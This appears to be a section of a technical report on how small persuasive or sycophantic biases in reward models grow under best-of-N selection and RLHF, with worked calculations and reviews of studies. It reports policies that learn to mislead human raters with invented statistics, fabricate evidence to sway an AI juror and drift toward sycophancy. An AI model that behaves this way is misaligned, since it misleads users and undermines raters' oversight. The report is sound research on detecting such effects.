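Suppose 10% of answers sound assured, and the rest of the reward varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, independently of tone. The best of 16 answers typically scores about 1.8 standard deviations above average. A bonus of 0.12 for an assured tone changes the winner only when the top candidates have close scores, so assured answers win about 12% of the time. If the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the bonus exceeds one standard deviation, and assured answers win about 40% of the time. If the candidates differ only in tone, an assured answer wins whenever the 16 include one, which happens 81% of the time.

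| N | Other reward varies by 1 | Other reward varies by 0.1 | No other variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 22% | 34% |
| 16 | 12% | 40% | 81% |
| 64 | 13% | 57% | 99.9% |

When candidates are nearly tied, the bias determines a large share of the selections at an ordinary N, but when they are widely spread, even a sixteenfold increase in N hardly changes the share of assured answers.

Best-of-N differs from a KL penalty here because it moves the policy by a fixed amount. As long as no two candidates tie, picking the best of 16 always moves the distribution of answers ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, from its starting point. The shift is mostly in whatever separates the candidates most. When content varies a lot, nearly all of the shift is in content, and the tone's odds rise as they would at b = 1.7. When content barely varies, much more of the shift is in tone, and the equivalent b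 is about 15.

Under a fixed λ, by contrast, the factor exp(b × d) does not depend on how much the rest of the reward varies, as long as the rest is independent of tone. The policy can improve its content and its tone at once, and each change adds its own KL penalty. But many developers watch the KL divergence during training and stop or adjust λ when it reaches a target. Training then has a nearly fixed KL budget, so near-ties matter again.

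Near-ties are probably common for some kinds of prompts. A capable policy may answer the used-car question 16 times with the same recommendation and the same risks, changing mainly the wording. If the reward model scores those replies within 0.1 of one another, a three-point ceiling on persuasion does little to stop the confident-sounding ones from winning.

### When optimization amplifies a feature

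The examples so far treat the bias as a constant bonus. Real rewards are less tidy, and Shapira and colleagues prove results that hold for any reward. They use covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Let g equal 1 for an answer with the unwanted feature and 0 otherwise, so that the average of g is the feature's share. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty,

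change in the feature's share = Cov(g, exp(b × r)) / Z

with the covariance and Z both taken over the starting policy's answers. Optimization therefore amplifies a feature exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high value of exp(b × r). For best-of-N, let U be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given one, so the median answer has a U of 0.5. Then

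change in the feature's share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Raising U to the power N − 1 leaves almost no weight on ordinary answers. With N = 16, the weight is 0.21 at the 90th percentile and 0.00003 at the median. This second result describes sampling and selection directly, whereas the first describes a policy that real training only approaches.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the first formula becomes

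change = p × (1 − p) × (average of exp(b × r) with the feature − average without it) / Z

where p is the starting share. In the example with b = 10, p(1 − p) is 0.09, the two averages are 3.32 and 1, and Z is 1.23, so the share rises by 0.17, from 10% to 27%. The p(1 − p) term also shows when there is little to amplify. If the starting policy corrects a false claim almost every time, p is close to zero, and moderate pressure barely moves it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from this effect, although the last column of the KL table shows that strong enough pressure can still bring out a rare feature.

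Under weak pressure the change is approximately b × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it). A developer can therefore tell which direction training will push from the average reward gap, which the mixed-pair statistic B predicts. At b = 1 the approximation gives a rise of 1.1 percentage points for the assured tone, which is correct. At b = 10 it gives 11 points, but the true rise is 17.

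Stronger optimization pressure can reverse the effect and make agreement less common. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and nearly all correcting answers have a reward of 0, but a few correcting answers score very high. Suppose one correcting answer in a hundred scores 5, and the starting policy agrees half the time. At b = 0.5 the policy agrees about 60% of the time, because agreement has the higher average reward. At b = 2 it agrees only about 3% of the time, because it now mostly gives the corrections that score 5.

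Optimization can also make a feature more common when its average effect on reward is zero or slightly negative, which matters for the ceiling argument. In the earlier example, 19 of 20 agreeing answers scored 0.12 above the corrections and the twentieth scored 3.9 below them, so agreement had a lower average reward. Even so, optimization makes agreement less common only while b is below about 0.3. By b = 10, the policy almost never gives the twentieth answer, and agreement has grown from 10% of answers to 26%, almost as much as it would have without that answer.

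### Testing the prediction on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues extended their reward model experiment, in which agreement scored higher on 30 to 40% of prompts, to check whether the direction of the reward gap predicts the effect of selection. The trivia and common-misconception questions came from SycophancyEval, a test set for measuring sycophancy. Some users suggested a wrong answer while admitting they were unsure, and others challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. The researchers produced the agreeing and correcting answers by instructing a model either to support the user's position or to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

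The share of prompts on which agreement scored higher was similar for all three reward models, so the largest did no better than the smallest. The share was slightly higher when users challenged an answer than when they suggested one. Two different models wrote the answers, which makes it less likely that the gap reflects quirks in one model's writing.

In the second half of the experiment, they sorted the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N with an ordinary policy that had not been told to agree or correct. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. After PPO training, the same policy was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts.

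Part of the best-of-N result follows from the design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and then picked the answers. The informative finding is that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write, some agreeing and some correcting, predicted the drift in another model's natural answers. The test covers only the direction of the drift, so we can't infer from it how much a gap of 0.12 would grow, and many of the gaps may have been much larger than that. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of instruction may have produced different styles, so some of the measured gap could be a preference for encouraging or assertive prose.

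The results partly support both sides of the argument about a ceiling. On 60 to 70% of these prompts, the reward favored correction, and more optimization made the policy more truthful. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on how large the gaps are in each direction and how often the starting policy agrees. The PPO comparison suggests an overall rise, but it involves only one pair of models.

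### Repeated rounds of data collection

Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The new labels correct many of the last round's errors, but a consistent taste among raters is harder to correct this way, partly because optimization removes the evidence about it.

A comparison is informative when only one of the two answers sounds assured. These comparisons eventually become scarce as the tone spreads. The table gives their number in a batch of 10,000, first when both answers come from the current policy, then when one comes from the starting policy, which sounds assured 10% of the time.

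| Current share of assured answers | Both from the current policy | One from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 27% | 3,900 | 3,200 |
| 69% | 4,300 | 6,500 |
| 98% | 390 | 8,800 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 9,000 |

As an assured tone becomes more common, comparisons at first become more informative about raters' preference for it. But once 98% of answers sound assured, only 390 comparisons in a batch of 10,000 pair an assured answer with one that isn't, and detecting a three-point preference reliably takes 2,200 such pairs. If every answer sounds assured, the preference can't be measured with any number of comparisons.

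Suppose a developer notices the problem and trains the raters to ignore tone. The new labels are unbiased, but if the new reward model learns only from comparisons between assured answers, those comparisons provide no evidence for or against assurance. If the model gives assured and plain answers the same reward, optimization multiplies the odds of an assured answer over a plain one by exp(0) = 1, so a policy that continues from its current state stays as assured as it was. Even raters who have come to dislike the tone could not lower its score, because they never see a plain answer to prefer.

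If the raters' taste stays the same and each round starts from the policy the last round produced, the effect compounds. Each round multiplies the odds by exp(b × d), as long as enough mixed comparisons remain for the reward model to relearn the bias. At b = 10, the assured share goes from 10% to 27% after one round, then to 55%, 80% and 93%. Four rounds at b = 10 have the same effect as one round at b = 40. If the developer restarts each round from the original policy, the share is 27% after every round.

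Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of labeling. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and also provided the measure of true quality. In each of four rounds, it labeled new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the policy's true score fell below zero once it had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive at that distance with every method of combining the data, although most of the gains came in the first three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

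The most reliable method was to restart from the original policy each round, with a reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. When the policy instead continued from the previous round, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which fits the concern about vanishing comparisons.

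These results are good evidence that fresh labels correct a reward model's mistakes. They can't show whether fresh labels correct biases in the raters' taste, because one model supplied both the labels and the definition of quality. If that model slightly favored assured answers, assurance would have counted as quality in the final measurement. Giving every answer a tone that originally appeared in 10% of answers takes only 2.3 nats, far less than the 200 nats at which the collapse occurred.

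Lost variety is a known problem in learning from comparisons. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that when both answers in each pair come from the current policy, training can fail to find a better answer that the starting policy rarely gives. In their example, which has two possible answers and adds one comparison per round, the failure can last for as many as ½ × exp(1 / (8λ)) rounds. That is only about 260 rounds at λ = 0.02, but about 134,000 at λ = 0.01. This result is a worst case, and the paper is concerned with discovering new abilities, but a plain style that training has nearly eliminated is in the same position as the rare better answer.

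As part of their remedy, Xie and colleagues draw one answer of each pair from the starting policy. In the assured-tone example, when the tone has reached a 98% share, this raises the number of informative comparisons from 390 to 8,800 in every 10,000. With that many, raters who have learned to ignore the tone can bring its reward close to zero, and raters who dislike it can make it negative. If raters still pick the assured reply 53% of the time, the reward model will learn the same reward of 0.12 for the tone again.

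## Comparing the bias with real quality: when a persuasion ceiling protects

Optimization that makes an assured tone habitual because of a 0.12 reward advantage also favors better content, which usually has a much larger advantage. At b = 10, training multiplies the odds of an assured tone by 3.3 and the odds of content worth 1.0 more by exp(10), or about 22,000. Someone who trusts the persuasion ceiling can therefore accept every calculation so far and still expect training to produce a much better policy that sounds slightly too sure of itself. This is the best objection to the argument that small biases dominate, and it is correct in the simplest model of optimization.

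### The bias's share of the reward gained

Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

Across the starting policy's answers, let the features vary independently, each following a bell curve (a normal distribution) with its own standard deviation s. Multiplying every answer's probability by exp(b × r), as the ideal policy under a KL penalty does, then moves a feature's average by b × w × s². Each unit of that movement is worth w, so the feature contributes b × w² × s² to the reward gained. Since b is the same for every feature, it cancels in the ratio:

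share of the reward gained = w²s² / (sum of w²s² over all features)

Best-of-N gives the same shares, although it moves the features by different amounts.

Suppose quality has a weight of 1.0, persuasiveness has a weight of 0.12, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An answer one standard deviation more persuasive than an equally good one then wins 53% of comparisons. Persuasiveness supplies 0.0144 / 1.0144, or 1.4%, of the reward gained. This share is far below 12% because a feature with a small weight both moves less and adds less reward per unit moved.

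The loss of quality is smaller still. Choosing the best of 16 answers by quality alone would raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations on average. Choosing by the biased reward raises quality by 1.75 and persuasiveness by 0.21.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same split for a reward made up of true quality plus independent noise. They point out that if nothing else went wrong, true quality would always rise with the learned reward, so the ceiling argument easily holds under these assumptions.

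### What changes the share

The formula depends on each feature's weighted spread, which is its weight times its standard deviation. A ceiling limits the weight on persuasiveness, but the standard deviations depend on the policy and the prompt.

| Situation | Weighted spread of quality | Weighted spread of persuasiveness | Share due to persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.0 | 0.12 | 1.4% |
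| Answers differ half as much in quality | 0.5 | 0.12 | 5.4% |
| Answers are nearly equal in quality | 0.1 | 0.12 | 59% |
| Persuasiveness varies three times as widely | 1.0 | 0.36 | 11% |
| Persuasiveness varies eight times as widely | 1.0 | 0.96 | 48% |
| 70 separate persuasive features | 1.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 14 persuasive features that tend to occur together | 1.0 | 0.99 | 50% |

The third row is the near-tie that made best-of-16 so sensitive to tone in the previous section. The bias dominates the reward gained here mainly because there was little quality to gain. With the bias, best-of-16 raises quality by 0.11 in log-odds instead of 0.18, and the difference of about 0.06 would change the outcome of fewer than two comparisons in a hundred.

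Many small biases can add up, but slowly if they are independent. It takes about 70 independent features with a weight of 0.12 to match one quality feature with a weight of 1.0. The figure of eight in the first section applies when an answer uses all the tricks at once. If features tend to occur together, as assurance, fluency and neat formatting plausibly do, the number lies in between. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, it takes 14.

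### Features that are easier to move than correctness

The rows on varying persuasiveness matter most when the question is too hard for the policy. Sixteen attempts may then all be wrong, so they don't differ in correctness, but they still vary in tone, length and number of citations.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward lowered a model's accuracy on legal questions by 0.43 across 320 held-out examples. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on four. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, the learned reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33%. *Better Call Reward* describes the failure as strategic abstention in its subtitle, so the change in style may have accompanied the loss of accuracy without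 causing it.

In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert gives his intuition that reinforcement learning will always optimize "the easiest objective to move". He offers it as an explanation for an April 2025 GPT-4o update in which a reward learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings overpowered the main rewards. The same pattern can appear when searching over prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an experiment by Wahi in which a new prompt, which had the model imitate the expected wording, raised a score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model identified defects no more precisely than before.

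### When persuasiveness and quality conflict

So far a persuasive answer has been as likely to be good as bad. If the two conflict, optimization can reduce quality. Let c be the correlation between persuasiveness and quality among the starting policy's answers. Under the ideal policy, average quality falls if

weighted spread of quality + c × (weighted spread of persuasiveness) < 0

With a spread of 1.0 for quality and 0.12 for the bias, the sum is positive even if persuasiveness and quality are perfectly negatively correlated. A ceiling of three points therefore rules out divergence, the most serious kind of domination, on prompts where the answers differ this much in quality. If quality's spread is only 0.1, divergence requires a correlation below −0.83, and if it is 0.05, a correlation below −0.42.

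Sycophancy comes close to a perfect conflict, since an answer that endorses a user's false belief can't also correct it. The outcome depends on how strongly raters reward the correction. If raters know the subject, they may value the correction at 2.0, and a bias of 0.12 toward agreement is harmless. If they can't tell who is right, they may give the correction no value, and the small bias then decides which answer the reward favors.

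### Rare answers with a very high score

The share formula assumes a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 5 to its reward and has no other effect. The variance of this bonus is only 0.025, so the formula would attribute 2.4% of the reward gain to it. A best-of-16 sample would rarely include such an answer. But a set of 1,000 candidates includes at least one 63% of the time, and it nearly always wins. Best-of-1,000 would therefore return an answer with the trick in about 60% of cases, and its content would be of roughly average quality.

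Theorists describe this danger by the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its starting point and being no better than before.

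The KL penalty doesn't help. Suppose one answer in a million has an error that adds 10,000 to its score. A policy that gives this answer once in every thousand responses gains 10 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.006 nats, yet the other 999 responses are no better than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal determines whether excessive optimization is merely useless or actively harmful.

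Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a chat model approximately followed a bell curve, and a search for unusually high-scoring text found little. If the policy produced the best text from that search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from the original model would exceed 13 nats. This suggests that errors in those two models were light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues think errors probably aren't independent of quality, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

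They also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A true ceiling on persuasion prevents it for one source of error, because if persuasion can add at most 0.12 to any answer, the trick that adds 5 cannot exist.

### A ceiling that truly binds

If no message can make raters choose it over an equally good one more than 53% of the time, and the reward model is accurate, then an answer's learned reward is its quality plus a credit for persuasion between 0 and 0.12. The protection then follows without assuming bell curves or independence.

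Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest learned reward. If that answer's quality were more than 0.12 below the best candidate's, even the full credit could not have given it the highest reward. The quality lost is therefore at most 0.12 for any N.

Under a KL penalty, the same reasoning applies to average quality minus the penalty. The starting policy has no penalty, so the optimal policy must score at least as high. Since persuasion adds at most 0.12 to that score, average quality can fall by at most 0.12, however weak the penalty. Raters who ignored persuasion would then prefer the original policy's answers at most about 53% of the time. Wherever the policy can use content that adds much more than 0.12 to quality, it will.

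This strong guarantee answers much of the worry about optimization pressure, because the damage to quality has a limit that doesn't depend on b. b can still have the large effects described in the previous section, such as a policy that sounds assured in 98% of its answers.

"Quality" in this guarantee means whatever raters reward apart from persuasion, and they can only reward what they notice. Suppose an assured answer contains a false claim. By the earlier calculation for dissenting raters, about 6% of raters must spot the error and reject the answer every time to cancel the three points gained from its tone. If fewer do, the assured wrong answer gets the higher reward. The guarantee still holds because the loss in rater-judged quality is at most 0.12, but a wrong drug dose could fall within that limit. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the share of false claims barely affected whether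 participants felt misled, which suggests that many errors go unnoticed.

### When the reward model extrapolates

The other assumption was that the reward model is accurate, and a ceiling on how far raters can be persuaded doesn't ensure that. Suppose assured answers in the training data contain a few emphatic phrases, counted as one unit of the feature, and raters choose them over plain answers 53% of the time. Because of the ceiling, raters would also choose answers with ten units only 53% of the time, but the training data contain no such answers. A reward model that adds a fixed amount per unit therefore gives ten units a reward of 1.2, ten times what it gives one unit.

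| Answer | Persuasion credit | Quality gain | Learned reward | Reward under the true ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, better advice | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten units of assurance, ordinary advice | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

Best-of-N with these two candidates returns the second, so the policy loses 1.0 in quality and gains a persuasive effect of 0.12. Raters who compared the two answers directly would choose the first about 71% of the time. The reward model was wrong about answers that raters had never judged, even though no rater was persuaded beyond the ceiling.

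Combining features can cause the same error. If the ceiling applies to the whole message, an answer that uses eight persuasive tricks still wins at most 53% of the time. But a reward model that learned each trick's score from different answers and adds the scores together will raise that answer's reward by 0.96.

Whether the policy reaches ten units depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. If one unit is a standard deviation of the starting policy's answers, the ideal policy moves the feature by b × 0.12 units, which is ten units at b = 83. That value of b corresponds to a penalty within the range that gave Ouyang and colleagues their best-rated models. The formula would also move quality by 83 standard deviations, which is absurd, because advice about a used car can improve only so much. Once the content is as good as the policy can make it, only features such as length and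 emphasis can still grow. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal policy. Selection moves the policy even less, since best-of-16 can't move any feature's average by more than about 1.8 standard deviations, so extrapolation is mainly a danger of training.

Length is the usual example. Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. They report that trained policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on length, as do models kept closer to their starting point during training. In the five-level study of flattery, ratings rose with mild agreement and fell with open flattery, so a straight line is a poor guess for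 persuasion.

A developer can check for this error before training the policy. The matched-pair test supplies plain and assured versions of the same answers, and a language model can write further versions with two, five and ten times as much assurance. If the reward model's score keeps rising while raters' choices level off, the reward model has not learned the ceiling.

### The over-optimization curves

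Gao and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that optimizing against a learned reward can make a policy worse by the standard used to label the reward model's training data. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one the gold model scored higher, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models with either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

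The gold score rose and then fell while the learned score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly errors overtake them. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, giving no better gold score at the same distance. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

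Quality fell in this experiment even though the labels had no noise and no persuasive bias. The share calculation can't produce such a fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, where the reward model's scores stop tracking quality. A ceiling on how far raters can be persuaded doesn't limit these errors. But the gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality, so the experiment leaves out raters who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation.

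Later work has broadly confirmed the pattern. The 2024 study of direct methods, which skip the reward model, found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers. With rewards based on written scoring rubrics, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical test on which the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the learned score went on to reach 72%. But a decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This reward still ranks answers correctly, so best-of-N picks the best of its samples however large N is. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which an imperfect reward can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery.

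The number of comparisons was the part that Gao and colleagues could not fit cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and N up to 8,192. For each dataset they recorded the highest gold score that any N achieved. It grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which fit the results for their smallest reward model with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line. Their theory gives a reason: a policy's gain over its starting point can be no larger than about

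σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data part of this limit by only about 40% if p is 1. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly ln(pM), further optimization can gain nothing more from the data.

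This helps to explain why a persuasive tone can outlast gains in quality. Learning that raters like a common tone takes thousands of comparisons, while finding ever better content gets slower as the data grow. Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and found much the same pattern. Because the noise was random, we can infer little from this result about raters who lean one way.

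### Selecting replies by their persuasiveness

The closest thing to a direct test of the ceiling is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 political conversations as a reward model that predicts how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. In new conversations with real people, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it expected to persuade most. The researchers measured the change in participants' opinions as before.

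| Models that wrote the replies | Extra persuasion from selection (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion and 405 billion parameters | +2.32 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, second study | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, third study | +0.80 |

For the leading commercial models, the weighted average gain over the two studies was 0.63 points. Anyone who believes in a ceiling can fairly cite these results, because the reward was designed only to increase persuasion and the reward model chose among 12 or 20 replies at every turn, yet the best models still gained less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication that imply hard psychological limits on persuasion.

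The gain for the open models was larger relative to where they started. Selection raised the small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. It also lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models' conversations by 2.22 points, although the reward was not designed to favor false claims. This is probably because selection favored replies with more claims, about one extra per conversation. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information in a separate condition, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause. The distinction matters little for a trained policy, since users get the false claims either way.

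Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies were more alike, which left the reward model little to choose from. If so, the spread of persuasiveness in the share formula was small. Its share of a reward that also includes quality could still be large, because the share depends on the ratio of the two spreads, and replies that resemble one another probably differ little in quality too. The gain would also be small if the reward model predicted belief change poorly, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

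The result is probably a lower bound. The candidates for each reply all came from the same instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect a reward model to do better when choosing across different instructions. Selection also only picks from what the model already writes, while training changes what it writes and can do so repeatedly.

### Training a policy to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive in environments built from records of human debate and persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied how such training affects honesty. Their 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models played prosecutors in criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey court. A larger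 AI model played the juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt after each of three rounds. The reward was almost entirely the change in that belief.

After 100 training steps, the average shift for a juror who started at a 10% belief in guilt rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with the smaller policy and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the larger one. The largest possible shift was 0.90, since the belief can't exceed 1. The policies also invented more evidence, as claims with no basis in a case's fixed list of facts rose from about one per game to more than six. This behavior carried over to two settings outside the training, showing a house to a buyer and giving nutrition advice.

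Across 8,800 games, misrepresentation and false information were associated with some of the largest shifts in belief, but so was logical argument. Honest and dishonest persuasion therefore both had a positive weight in the reward, and training could reinforce whichever the policy could vary more easily.

An AI juror may be far easier to persuade than a person, so the size of these shifts doesn't show where the human ceiling lies. The juror's belief had a fixed ceiling of its own, and the trained policies came close to it. But because the reward didn't penalize inventing evidence, that ceiling did not limit how many false claims the policies used to persuade the juror.

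## Testing trained models for the effect

The previous sections predict how a policy changes when training optimizes a reward with a small persuasive bias. A developer can test this directly by giving the same prompts to checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved during training, and comparing their answers.

### The checkpoint test

The developer needs several hundred prompts with answers that can be checked without the raters, for instance with an answer key, software tests or experts with unlimited time. Every checkpoint answers every prompt. Raters from the usual pool then accept or reject each answer under the usual time limit, without knowing which checkpoint wrote it. For each checkpoint, the developer records how often raters accept its answers (approval), how often the answers are correct, and how often raters accept the wrong ones.

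Approval alone is ambiguous, because it mixes the other two:

approval = accuracy × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

With invented figures, here are three ways in which training could raise it:

| Effect of training | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval | Rater error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
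| Answers become more persuasive | 50% | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Answers become clearer | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 25% |
| Answers become more accurate | 65% | 80% | 40% | 66% | 27% |

In the second row, approval and rater error rise while accuracy stays flat, the pattern that supports this report's argument. If approval rises because accuracy does, and raters catch as many wrong answers as before, the result counts against the argument. Flat approval after long training also counts against it, because a policy that had learned to persuade its raters would get higher approval.

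A more accurate policy still gets the hardest questions wrong. Raters struggle with those questions too, so they may accept a larger share of its errors even if it writes no more persuasively. The developer should therefore compare acceptance rates for wrong answers only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong.

The test needs about 400 independent judgments per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two acceptance rates near 50%, and about 4,400 to detect a three-point difference. A test with 250 questions can reliably detect only differences of twelve points or more.

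Even a clear result doesn't show how large the original bias was. If raters accept 20 percentage points more of the wrong answers after training, the cause could be a three-point bias that optimization enlarged or a 20-point bias that was there from the start. The matched-pair test on the starting policy's answers can distinguish the two. If raters prefer the assured answer in 53% of pairs, and the share of assured answers then rises from checkpoint to checkpoint as optimization pressure grows, the small-bias explanation is well supported. If they prefer it in 70% of pairs, the persuasion ceiling was set too low.

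Few published experiments include all of these measurements. For example, Shapira and colleagues found that the sign of the reward gap predicted the drift toward sycophancy, but they had no raters judge the selected answers.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers

The best-known experiment with human raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared a policy before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that passed a set of tests. The researchers trained both seven-billion-parameter policies with PPO.

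The reading experiments used two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar passages, the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human labels to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study showed that raters mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

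Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. Raters earned more for correct judgments, didn't know which policy had written an answer, and never saw the same question twice. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Rater error, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
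|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three, which matches the second row of the invented table. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained policy's answers. They didn't seem to be trying less, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

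The trained policy learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and selected quotations, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and raters were misled far less often.

If these results are right, they contradict the assumed ceiling on persuasion more than they show a small effect growing. After training, raters accepted up to 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers, which is eight times that ceiling. Nobody ran a matched-pair test on the starting policy, so the effect of a single persuasive feature on these raters is unknown.

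#### The dispute over the setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and found problems that the original paper didn't mention. The code cut off the reading passages after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88% of cases the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models never saw the passages. When they ran the original code, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, which is a sensible strategy for a policy that lacks the information to answer.

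They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, using a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and showing the passages to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but left the text out again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of learned reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. That pattern thus seems to depend on details of the setup beyond the missing text.

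Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and reran only one of the three setups. In programming, length limits cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect. The original researchers reply there that many companies train with shortened text, and say they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to read it.

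Both sides are partly right, and the weighted spreads explain why. A reward model that doesn't have the passage can't reward correct answers, so the weighted spread of quality is close to zero and persuasiveness provides nearly all of the reward that the policy can gain. When the reward model has the passage, correct answers get much more reward than persuasive ones, and the policy learns to answer correctly. The original study is therefore reasonable evidence about tasks that raters can't check, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers usually give the policy and the reward model the necessary information.

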